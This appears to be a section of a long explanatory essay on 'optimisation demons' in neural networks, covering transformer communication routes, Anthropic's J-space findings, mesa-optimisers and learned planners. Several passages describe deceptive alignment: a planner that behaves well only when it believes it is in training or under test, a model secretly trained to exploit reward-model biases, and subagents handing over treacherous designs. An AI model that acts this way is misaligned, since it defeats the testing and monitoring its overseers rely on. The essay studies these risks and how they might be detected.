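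Sharing a channel helps even if channels aren't scarce at the start. When a commenter asked what would change if networks began like the crowded house, Wentworth answered that reusable parts would then be hard to produce, because selection would need many bits to get a component that does the same thing in many settings. A reliable shared route is one such part, and selection doesn't have to produce it again for a subsystem that joins later.

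### What distance means in a transformer

Information in a transformer can travel up through the layers, across to later token positions, and back to the first layer through the text the model writes.

The skip connections give each token position a running total, called the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, this is 768 numbers. Every attention head and every neuron reads the total and adds something to it, so a head in the first layer can pass information directly to a neuron in the twelfth, without relays. *The Telephone Theorem* describes the kind of loss that occurs in a chain of relays. If ten people pass on the result of a coin toss by note, and each misreads it 11% of the time, the last note carries only about 0.005 bits about the coin. In the residual stream, a contribution stays in the total unless later components cancel or obscure it.

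The components share the stream's 768 dimensions. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction and responds to another, so the connection between two neurons depends on the angle between what the first writes and what the second reads. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures such connections with a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix one component writes through, R is the matrix another reads through, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C runs from 0 to 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. With random directions, C² averages exactly 1/768, so a typical cosine is about 0.03. Among the roughly 620 million possible neuron connections in the smallest GPT-2, Wang found 140,927 with a cosine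 of 0.2 or more, while chance alone would produce about 14.

The 6-bit illustration leaves out the need for the sender and the receiver to use the same direction. For a given pair of neurons, a chance match of 0.2 or better takes about 25 bits. A subsystem could avoid needing most of these bits by writing in a direction that many components already read.

Wang found that distance between layers does not prevent attention heads from linking. In the smallest GPT-2, the strongest links between heads spanned a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs, and the share of linked pairs roughly doubled with distance. The links came from training. Two Pythia models started at chance level, and within 1,000 steps between 61% and 84% of head pairs were coupled above chance in the connections that influence where a head attends. Pairs with directions closer to a right angle than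 chance would give appeared only later and kept increasing. This pattern should make it harder for a demon to ride along, and it was the more common one in the connections through which one head copies another's output.

The map comes from the weights alone, so it shows which routes a network could use but not what travels along them. The models are also small and old by current standards. But they rely heavily on some of these routes. When Wang deleted two directions from the residual stream of each of six models, the models lost 82–96% of their ability to continue a repeated sequence. Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had already found that heads in different layers can communicate through subspaces of one or two dimensions. Such narrow routes leave plenty of room in the stream for other signals.

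Information travels between token positions through attention. A recurrent network, which passes its state from each position to the next, needs 1,000 steps to connect two words 1,000 positions apart. A transformer needs one, as Vaswani and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) adds that gradients can also flow directly between distant positions without weakening. An attention head uses the same weights at every position, so once training has built a head that copies names from the previous sentence, that head can also copy a name from fifty pages back, along with anything else its weights happen to pick out. However, a position can take in only what earlier layers have computed at that position and the ones before it.

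The results of a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text. The model picks a token, which enters the first layer at the next position. This route is narrow because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while the residual stream holds hundreds or thousands of numbers at every position. The text is available to all later processing and to outside readers. The training objective seldom determines every word, so the text can also depend on things the reward never selected for, as it would if the gremlin hypothesis were right.

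### A widely read format inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models have a set of internal directions that an unusually large number of components read. They compare this to the global workspace theory of the human mind, in which many specialised processes run separately and information becomes conscious when it enters a common space that they can all read.

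Gurnee and colleagues used a tool called the Jacobian lens. A slight change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and a matrix of slopes describes by how much. They averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts, then multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each token. For every layer, this gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Moving the state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Their term "J-space" refers to the set of states that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most.

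In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Readable concepts appeared between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In this band, around 25 of the directions were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the state.

That small share has large effects. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

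To test whether many circuits read the same direction, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers correctly. Across a wider range of subjects, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did badly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

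The weights show a similar pattern. In the middle layers, the blocks of neurons amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but gave no such boost to the directions that single neurons write. A few attention heads also specialised in carrying J-space content between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads most specialised in this, a third of the top 25 words in the lens dropped out at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% when they switched off random heads. Switching off the specialised heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, but it cut the model's success rate from 54% to 9% in an experiment where the researchers planted a concept in its state and asked it to report what it noticed.

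The text the model writes can carry some of the information instead. Removing the J-space's strongest contents hurt the model's answers to mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out its steps.

These are a developer's findings about its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they discussed the report several times with one of the researchers while it was still changing, so their commentary isn't a fully independent check.

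### Easier to ride and easier to see

A subsystem should need fewer bits to ride on what training selects if it writes in a format like this. It doesn't have to match each receiver separately, because many components already read the format and the layers amplify it. Nobody has measured how many bits this saves, or found a demon that uses such a format.

The same breadth should make a rider easier to see, because an average over many contexts picks up signals that widely influence what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to score it, and to keep this secret. The lens revealed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was only what 17 times 23 is. It never revealed them in a comparison model without the hidden objective.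 The objective isn't a demon, because people put it there on purpose, but the result shows that something irrelevant to the task can be present in the shared format across different prompts, and that a researcher can find it there.

A demon that used the J-space would also take up some of its limited room. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were visible in the lens at any time, and a change of topic cleared out the old contents within a few words. Anything a demon kept there permanently would presumably displace something useful now and then, though the case of "reward" and "bias" suggests that a model can keep permanent contents there anyway.

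Most information travels outside the J-space, however. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language was evidently also travelling by a route that the swap didn't affect. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when it had to report the width. A subsystem whose work had become routine might also run outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason not to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. Another is that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token.

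A widely read channel probably makes a demon's signals both easier to set up and easier to detect, but only if they use that channel. A signal with a single receiver would be harder to set up by chance, and a lens built from averages could easily miss it. Testing components one at a time might miss it too. In the smallest GPT-2, five attention heads that researchers had identified one at a time accounted for 60.8% of the ability to continue repeated sequences. When Wang froze the group of 30 heads that contained them, 94.7% of the ability disappeared. The other 25 heads did almost nothing individually, so testing them one by one would have missed them.

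### Whether a transformer has long distances at all

In his reply to *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, Lucius Bushnaq mainly objected that current networks have very few separate interface points. He would often count all the units of an input layer as one point, because they sit side by side in the network's causal structure. The output is the only other point. He wrote that a transformer or a plain network of fully connected layers can bring any two inputs together "just by changing two parameters".

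This is literally true for the fully connected network. Each unit in the first layer has a weight for every input, so two weights are enough to combine any two inputs. A transformer needs more parameters, because a head connects two tokens when its query direction at one position matches a direction present at the other, and each direction involves hundreds of parameters. But the connection still takes a single attention step, and *Talking Heads* suggests that one or two dimensions can be enough to carry a signal between heads.

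Bushnaq named convolutional networks as the only prominent exception he could think of. These networks are mostly used for images, and each unit reads only a small patch of the layer below. With filters three pixels wide and a picture 224 pixels wide, no unit can depend on both edges until about the 112th layer. Wentworth's example of two pixels far apart in both the image and the network fits this case well. Designers usually shorten the distance, though. If each layer halves the resolution, seven layers are enough. For sequences, Vaswani and colleagues give a path length proportional to n/k, where n is the sequence length and k is the filter width. Filters that skip positions at widening intervals reduce this to the logarithm of n to base k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the path is on the order of 100 layers without skipping and about 3 with it.

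Bushnaq was less sure about brains. He thought few nerves connect them to the rest of the nervous system compared with the number of connections inside, and he asked people who knew neuroscience to correct him. Even if he's right that brains have few interface points, the distances inside them can still be long. Signals have to travel along physical fibres, and two regions with no fibre between them need relays. Interface points can also be far apart in time. Wentworth counted a particular observation and a particular action by a person as two interface points, and years may separate them. According to Gurnee and colleagues, what people hold in working memory fades within seconds, whereas a transformer can look up its internal state from any earlier position.

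The objection seems largely right for transformers, but it weakens the guarantee, not the demon. A subsystem could link the first page of a document to the last in one attention step. If "long" means many steps inside the network, a theorem about long distances wouldn't cover this subsystem, even though it is exactly the kind someone would want the theorem to exclude. If "long" means hard to build, the theorem covers less and less as training proceeds, because every shared route makes further connections easier to build.

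Wentworth's post also contains a version of the argument that doesn't depend on distance. He suggested that information that reaches many interface points inside the system should match information that appears repeatedly in the environment next to those points. This version suits a network with a widely read format better, because it depends on how many places a signal reaches. Like the distance-based version, it has no proof, and free rides are just as much of a problem for it.

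Distance may also matter for computation, even where moving information is easy. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21 at the top about 71% of the way through the network. The next result, 42, reached the top after about another 8% of the network's depth, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Each result could have reached any later layer at once, but the model still had to compute them in order. A demon that only passed a signal along could use a single step, but one that had to combine several facts before acting would need a chain of working parts. A shared route would save it only the work of connecting those parts.

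## How demons differ from mesa-optimisers and spurious structure, and what each puts at risk

Demons and mesa-optimisers differ and threaten different things, though the two ideas share a history and people still confuse them. Training can produce a mesa-optimiser with no demon in it, and neither H59 nor a meiotic driver searches for anything, whereas a mesa-optimiser does. A demon that combined several facts and worked out the consequences before acting would look a lot like a mesa-optimiser.

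### What makes a network a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires a network to run its own search, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. Good behaviour alone can't show that a network does this.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is what training scores. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search uses to rank its options, so only a system that searches has one. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, and training keeps whichever one happens to produce a good score. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from the network's actions. Everything has one, even a brick, because any behaviour can be described as a goal.

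Their toy model shows why training might favour a search. Suppose a network will face N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend. It can use f(x) of them to build a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best choice is a search worth 5 bits, which raises the total for each situation from 100 bits to 102.5. With 40 situations, the best choice is a search worth 20 bits, which raises the total from 25 to 35. So a search helps more as the environment gets more varied.

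The model rests on what Hubinger and colleagues call "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Gradient descent would also have to build the search algorithm in small steps, and a partial one may be useless. But if training does produce a mesa-optimiser as the model describes, it's because searching improves the score, whereas a demon needn't improve anything.

### Whole or part, search or no search, contribution or attachment

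Three questions distinguish most of the odd things that might turn up in a trained system: whether the thing is the whole system or a part of it, whether it searches, and whether selection keeps it for what it contributes or because it is attached to something else.

The table also covers shortcut features, which work on the training data but may fail elsewhere. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so heading for anything red would earn a perfect score.

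| | Whole or part? | Does it search? | Why does selection keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimiser | Whole network | Yes | Its search improves the score |
| Optimisation demon | Part | Perhaps | It has tied itself to something that improves the score |
| Passive unintended channel | Part | No | It happens to share parts with something that improves the score |
| Shortcut feature | Part | No | It improves the score on the training data |
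| Local minimum | Neither (it is a place in the search space) | No | Every small change makes the score worse |

Spurious internal structure has no row because the term means only that the structure corresponds to nothing in the environment, and leaves open why selection keeps it. A passive channel may well be spurious, but a shortcut isn't, because the red paint is really there. A demon may or may not be spurious, since the dispatcher's files may describe real shipments accurately. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* accordingly lists spurious internal abstractions and demons as separate things for a proof to rule out.

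The question about wholes and parts is the least reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that an agent may accidentally create other agents whenever it searches a space rich enough to contain them. For the searching agent, anything it creates this way is a subsystem. But when gradient descent does the searching, the network it finds is the whole product. The same object can also be both, as in a modern chess engine, where training shapes the network as a whole and the engine then uses it as one component among several.

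In the discussion of *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth placed demons one level further down, as products of the second optimiser, just as evolution produces cells and enzymes in his chemical example. He thought that the work on mesa-optimisers already described the relation between the second optimiser and its demons fairly well, but did not explain how the second optimiser gets started.

### Some hard cases

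Human beings are mesa-optimisers produced by natural selection. A brain is only part of a body, but it searches through possible plans, and natural selection kept brains because planning helped their owners survive and reproduce. Contraception shows that people's goals differ from what selection favours, but not that brains persisted by being attached to something else that selection favoured. People were daemons in Yudkowsky's older usage, but they are not under the narrower definition.

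A driving gene is nearly the opposite of a mesa-optimiser. It is a small part of the genome, performs no search, and contributes nothing to the animal. But the driver in mice makes sperm that lack it swim badly, which gives sperm that carry it an advantage. The driver's own activity creates this link between carrying it and being selected, so it qualifies as a demon.

Suppose the agent in the maze is a capable planner that searches for the quickest way to something red. Its goal is wrong, but during training that goal always leads it to the door, so selection keeps the planner. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. It isn't a demon, however bad its goal is, because it does the work that training rewards.

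A useless circuit that shares parts with a useful one is harder to classify. On all three questions, the unintended branch in the three-weight network could be mistaken for a demon, but unlike a demon, it did nothing to create its link to the useful circuit. To tell such a circuit from a demon, a researcher has to know how the link arose, which the finished network may not show.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

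Christiano divided daemons into two kinds. An upstream daemon pursues something that happens to produce good performance, while a downstream daemon performs well because good performance serves its ends. If punctual ships make money, a dispatcher who simply loves punctual ships is like an upstream daemon. A dispatcher who keeps his route profitable to protect his side business is like a downstream one.

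The maze planner that seeks red things is upstream, and wider testing is a good way to catch it. Suppose 1% of new mazes contain a blue door or a red object that isn't a door. The chance of seeing none of these in 300 random mazes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Once training includes such mazes, the agent earns less reward by seeking red, so gradient descent pushes against it.

Testing does much less against a downstream daemon. If the planner wants red things but has worked out that it must go to doors to survive training, it will go to the blue door whenever it believes it is in training or under test. Testing it on 300 mazes, or even three million, will then expose it only if it makes a mistake. If it fails to recognise one maze in 10,000 as a test, 300 mazes have only about a 0.03% chance of catching it, because only 1% of mazes could expose it even when it doesn't recognise the test. Training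 on the failures may make things worse by teaching it to recognise tests better.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a close counterpart, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser learns enough about the base objective to pursue it as a means to another goal. This requires far more than an upstream daemon does. The system must represent its training, or at least the fact that its behaviour now affects what happens to it later, and it must have a goal that extends beyond the present task.

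Mesa-optimisers and demons also overlap here. A downstream daemon contributes to the score in order to persist. It is a mesa-optimiser if it is the whole network, but if it is a part that uses its good performance to keep its place in the network, it is also a demon, of the kind that has a model of the training process.

### Reasoners inside a perfect search over programs

Christiano's other well-known case concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that involves no training and considers every possible computer program. It halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length and discards programs whose output contradicts the data.

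Christiano argued that reasoners inside some of these programs could gain control of the predictions. A short program can simulate a universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules but can produce complex results. If intelligent beings arose in such a universe, they might work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make an important decision. They could then have their universe output correct predictions to keep the program's weight, and a false one when it mattered to them.

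Suppose a program that describes our physics and picks out the right camera takes 1,000 bits, and a program with reasoners who imitate that camera takes 990. The second program starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the first, and that ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly. Christiano later admitted, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that his original account was unclear, and retold it as a story about a very long-lived civilisation that comes to believe it exists in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

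These reasoners are downstream daemons, since they predict well for their own purposes. But unlike Wentworth's demons, which depend on an imperfect search, they arise because the universal prior includes every program, however long it takes to run. *Tessellating Hills* also distinguishes the safety problems of perfect searchers from the demons that exploit imperfect ones. A more powerful search would let Wentworth's ball get past the bump to the steep drop, but it would also reach more programs of the kind that worried Christiano.

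One objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does, so it's unclear how they could look for universes where somebody uses it. A reply under the post argued that understanding a method well enough to influence it often takes much less power than running it. That seems right, since Christiano and Xu can't compute the prior either but can still reason about it. But the reply doesn't settle how much of the prior's weight belongs to programs with such reasoners, and some researchers doubt that these programs have most of the weight.

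The case has little direct bearing on today's training, because gradient descent adjusts one network of fixed size and doesn't come close to searching every program.

### Networks that have learned to look ahead

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers have since found something close to it in small networks that play games.

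*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses the internals of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on to targets among walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game. It stores its plans in "path channels", each of which is a grid of numbers that matches the board. A high number on a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction.

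The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 board by strengthening the connections that extend paths.

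Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Their network does seem to search, but it's less clear that it explicitly represents an objective. Its reward falls by 0.1 for every step, so shorter routes earn more, yet the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to take the shorter route because that one joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. I would call it a borderline mesa-optimiser, because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective and at least part of this network's objective lies in how its search runs.

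Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the results. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the agent's future moves from its internal state, and then tried to change its plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the patterns for the long route to the network's third layer. The agent took that route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns. For the routes of boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, as you would expect from a search with more time.

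The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an external search, but the network plays well on its own. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the middle layers had found the winning move and later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that met similar criteria and were solved by the network. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

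The network's look-ahead worked normally in these positions. It represented later moves of the winning line, and interfering with those representations made the winning move less likely. But the late layers favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, provided the first evidence of look-ahead in Leela. They found an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network handles information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers more than one line of play. But information about the seventh move was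 faint, and different attention heads mattered in different types of position, so it is hard to say whether the network has one general search procedure or a collection of narrower tricks.

Training rewards Leela's network for matching the choices of the engine's external search, so its look-ahead is less surprising than the Sokoban network's planning.

### Why these planners are not evidence of demons

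Planning helps these networks with the task that training rewards. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the Sokoban network's 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced that share by 10.5%.

This kind of test can't rule out a demon on its own. If the shipping firm sacked its dispatcher, the route would stop making money and he would look indispensable, but only because he has arranged things so that nobody else can run the route. The better comparison is with a firm that never hired him, which would do just as well with an ordinary dispatcher. For a neural network, that means training another one without the suspect part and seeing whether it scores worse.

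Nobody has made that exact comparison for the path channels, but there are good reasons to think they would pass. They hold the routes of the boxes, which a player needs to know. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kind of machinery in four other networks they trained from different random starts, which suggests that the task requires it.

The late layers of the chess network look more suspicious because they discard correct answers, but the last layer as a whole improves play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, adding the last layer raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268, an advantage that should win about 97% of the points. The ratings don't show whether the layer's preference for safe play contributes to this gain. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference is a sensible generalisation from ordinary positions that fails in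 rare tactical ones, which would make it more like a shortcut feature than a demon.

To identify a demon, a study would have to find a part that training strengthened even though a network without it would score at least as well. It would also have to show that the part's own response to selection tied it to what training selects. The chess and Sokoban studies looked for planning and report no such evidence.

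### What each one puts at risk

One risk is to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. If Wentworth's matching argument held, a researcher who found a concept travelling a long way inside a network could look for its counterpart in the world. Passive channels, spurious structure and demons all make this unreliable, because the researcher may give a busy channel a meaning it doesn't have.

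EURISKO's records show how a demon could mislead in this way. Anyone who judged its rules by the discoveries credited to them would have badly overrated H59. In a neural network, a demon might appear to represent whatever it was riding on, and what it appeared to represent might change when training began to favour something else.

Ordinary correlation can also mislead. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier probes of the Sokoban network gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Attempts to redirect the agent's own movement succeeded 20.7% of the time with the probes and 53.2% with the path channels. A mesa-optimiser need not cause this problem. The Sokoban planner's internal map closely matches the board, and that match made it possible to understand the planner. But even a correct match doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of behaviour, as the forgotten puzzles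 show.

Another risk is that a system behaves differently outside training, which can happen without any demon or search. An agent with a simple habit of turning towards red will go wrong when the doors are blue instead of red. A planner that seeks red is more worrying, because it can still find efficient routes in a new maze but will use them to reach red things instead of the door. A passive channel could also behave unexpectedly, because the loss may never have measured what the channel does with its signal.

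Only systems that pursue something pose the risk of goals that the objective never specified. Hubinger and colleagues divide this risk in two. Training might produce a powerful search that nobody intended, which might then take extreme actions to maximise its objective. Or developers might accept a search, but it optimises for the wrong thing. A mesa-optimiser can cause either problem, but a demon can do so only if it searches, and the known examples don't. Demons without goals can still do harm. For example, a driving gene can leave mice sterile.

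In the Sokoban network, the gap between the reward and the learned values was harmless. Whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal is "unresolved", according to Taufeeque and colleagues. A downstream daemon would be the most dangerous case because it would combine all three risks. It would have its own goal, behave well until it judged that training was over, and have a reason to make its internal workings look like those of a system that simply did its job.

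## What removes or limits a subsystem that rides on selection

In the three-weight network, the unintended channel D lasted indefinitely because the loss ignored it. If D interferes with the network's answers, the loss registers the harm and training works against it. As an illustration, add a penalty on D to the same network:

L = (1 − wu)² + (wv)²

With the same starting weights and step size as before, the first step still raises D from 0.05 to about 0.095, compared with 0.098 without the penalty. By the inner-product rule, the shared weight adds 0.0475 to D, and the penalty subtracts only 0.0026. The penalty would have to be about 18 times as large to stop D from growing on that step.

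| Steps | w | v | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.499 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 0.641 | 0.406 | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.885 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.888 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The penalty acts late because the gradient for v is 2w²v, which is tiny while w is small. As training increases w because of C, it also strengthens the penalty's effect on v. D peaks at about five times its starting strength, then loses around 16% per step. A harmful subsystem can therefore grow for a while before training removes it, and a researcher who looked only at step 7 would misjudge where D was heading.

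### Weight decay and dropout

Penalising D directly requires somebody to write D into the loss, which is impossible for a channel that nobody has thought of. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of every weight, doesn't require anyone to identify the channel first. If the loss is the original one plus 0.01(w² + u² + v²), with no penalty on D, each step shrinks v by 0.2% and nothing pushes it back up, so v halves about every 350 steps. The penalty also acts on w and u, but the main loss keeps them large enough that C settles at 0.99 instead of 1.

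Weight decay slowly removes unrewarded channels and slightly weakens rewarded ones. It has much less effect on a subsystem that useful performance depends on, because training to reduce the loss also maintains that subsystem's weights.

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If each unit has a 10% chance of being off, a chain of ten units is intact only about 35% of the time. Long channels therefore become unreliable, including any that a demon might use. But dropout also selects for spare copies of useful units, and a demon that relies on the same units benefits from those copies. Dropout might also favour subsystems with redundancy, which would be harder to remove later.

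### Whether the smallest circuit could contain a daemon

Weight decay slightly penalises unnecessary machinery. Christiano's *Open question* considers the extreme case, a search that keeps only the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves the problem. Suppose a daemon uses 1,000 gates to make predictions and another 50 to work out whether predicting well serves its purposes. During the search, the answer is always yes. Replacing those 50 gates with a fixed "yes" leaves a 1,000-gate circuit that predicts just as well and can't later decide to stop.

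Another version of Christiano's intuition is that if a daemon solves the problem, some part of it must do the solving, so a smaller circuit that does only that work should already exist inside the daemon. More generally, he suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem involves no daemons, and he blamed the trouble with the universal prior on "too much compute".

The smallest circuit that performs a task can't contain a subsystem that contributes nothing, because deleting that subsystem would leave a smaller circuit that performs at least as well. A subsystem that does useful work might remain, but only if no smaller circuit could perform the task as well.

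This intuition is hard to prove. "Daemon" has no clear definition, and Christiano also worried that the two kinds of work might be tangled together. In the extreme case, the circuit is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can efficiently work out which gates do what. The 50 unnecessary gates then can't be picked out and replaced. A smaller circuit may still exist, but no efficient procedure can build it from the scrambled one, which rules out the most obvious style of proof.

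Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 work on mesa-optimisers, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that solves a set of tasks may be deceptive. He granted that a deceptive model wastes time checking whether it is still in training, so a penalty on computation ought to count against it. But he countered with an argument from meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. If a circuit has to handle a huge variety of tasks of the form "here are some labelled pictures, now label this one", the smallest one might contain a learning algorithm that trains a model on the examples and then runs it, rather than storing an answer to each task.

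The outer search made the learning algorithm small, but the models that algorithm finds may not be. The algorithm may, for instance, search for models with short descriptions, and Hubinger thought that the simplest program for a complex enough task would probably be an optimiser with the wrong goal. If the inner search picks a deceptive model for even one task, the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that task, although Hubinger remarked that the circuit is in a sense doing its best to solve the problem. The guarantee for the circuit doesn't extend to the models it creates.

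In his formal argument, he combines all the tasks into a single task that starts by choosing one of them at random. The smallest circuit that does well on average across the set is also the smallest circuit for the combined task. So if that circuit behaves deceptively on any task in the set, the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A commenter noticed that this proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It would work for any property of the circuit's behaviour, so it shows that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to one about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said he had included the story about learning to make the assumptions plausible. The case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the smallest circuit would really learn.

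Another commenter doubted this, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write down the finished policy, a limit that doesn't apply to a perfect search for small circuits. Such a search could replace the learning with its results, just as Christiano's version replaces the daemon's reasoning with a "yes". Hubinger replied that storing results takes more gates as the number of tasks grows. If each stored result takes 10 gates and a learning algorithm takes 10,000, the algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it's hard to imagine beating a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a plain table would be larger, but still expected good direct heuristics to beat a general search.

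Hubinger's premise seems plausible for very broad sets of tasks, but its second half, that the inner search finds something deceptive, is itself in dispute. The argument removes the hoped-for guarantee that small circuits are safe, but it gives no reason to think they are usually dangerous.

### Agents that can read their own subagents

Jessica Taylor considered a different safeguard, in which the system that creates a subagent can see what the subagent knows. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), she imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. Their rocket might reach Neptune and also carry robots that serve the aliens.

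Taylor found it odd that the agent would learn more by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets. Her toy model shows when this could happen. In the model, a rocket design is a string of bits, and it works only if its output from a hash function, which scrambles the string irreversibly, starts with 100 zeros. Finding such a string by trial and error would take around 10³⁰ attempts, but checking one takes a moment. The subagent knows two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and gives the agent the treacherous one. The agent checks that it works and uses it, because it prefers a treacherous rocket to no rocket.

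If the agent could see both designs, it would ignore the subagent's advice and choose the honest one. Taylor argued that since the agent is running the simulation, it should in principle be able to find out everything the subagent knows, so an ideal agent would have no daemon problem. A commenter suspected that extracting the knowledge might be possible but would conflict with running efficiently.

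Taylor accepted a similar limit twelve days later in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. She now thought her earlier argument held in some cases but probably not in all. If the most efficient way to solve certain problems is to run subagents that nobody can fully inspect, the most efficient agents will have daemons and will spend some of their resources restraining them.

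Her analogy was cancer in whales. A tumour can kill a whale, but it can't then live the life of a whale, and anything that did would need its own defences against cancer. So cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with other creatures that feed and grow as whales do. Similarly, a daemon that took over an agent would have to control daemons of its own. Unless it is "daemons all the way down", some agent in the series must have defences that work, which suggests that an agent can have effective defences and still be efficient.

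Defences against these subsystems might still take a lot of resources. Taylor imagined a world that uses 10% more resources to protect itself against its nations, each of which uses 10% more to protect itself against its cities, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. If these increases multiply, five levels add 61% to the total and twenty levels make it almost seven times as large. One reader thought this kind of overhead could rule out a proof that safe systems are as efficient as unsafe ones, but probably wouldn't end hopes of building safe systems in practice. Another doubted the whole picture because the brain's visual system has never seemed to try to take over.

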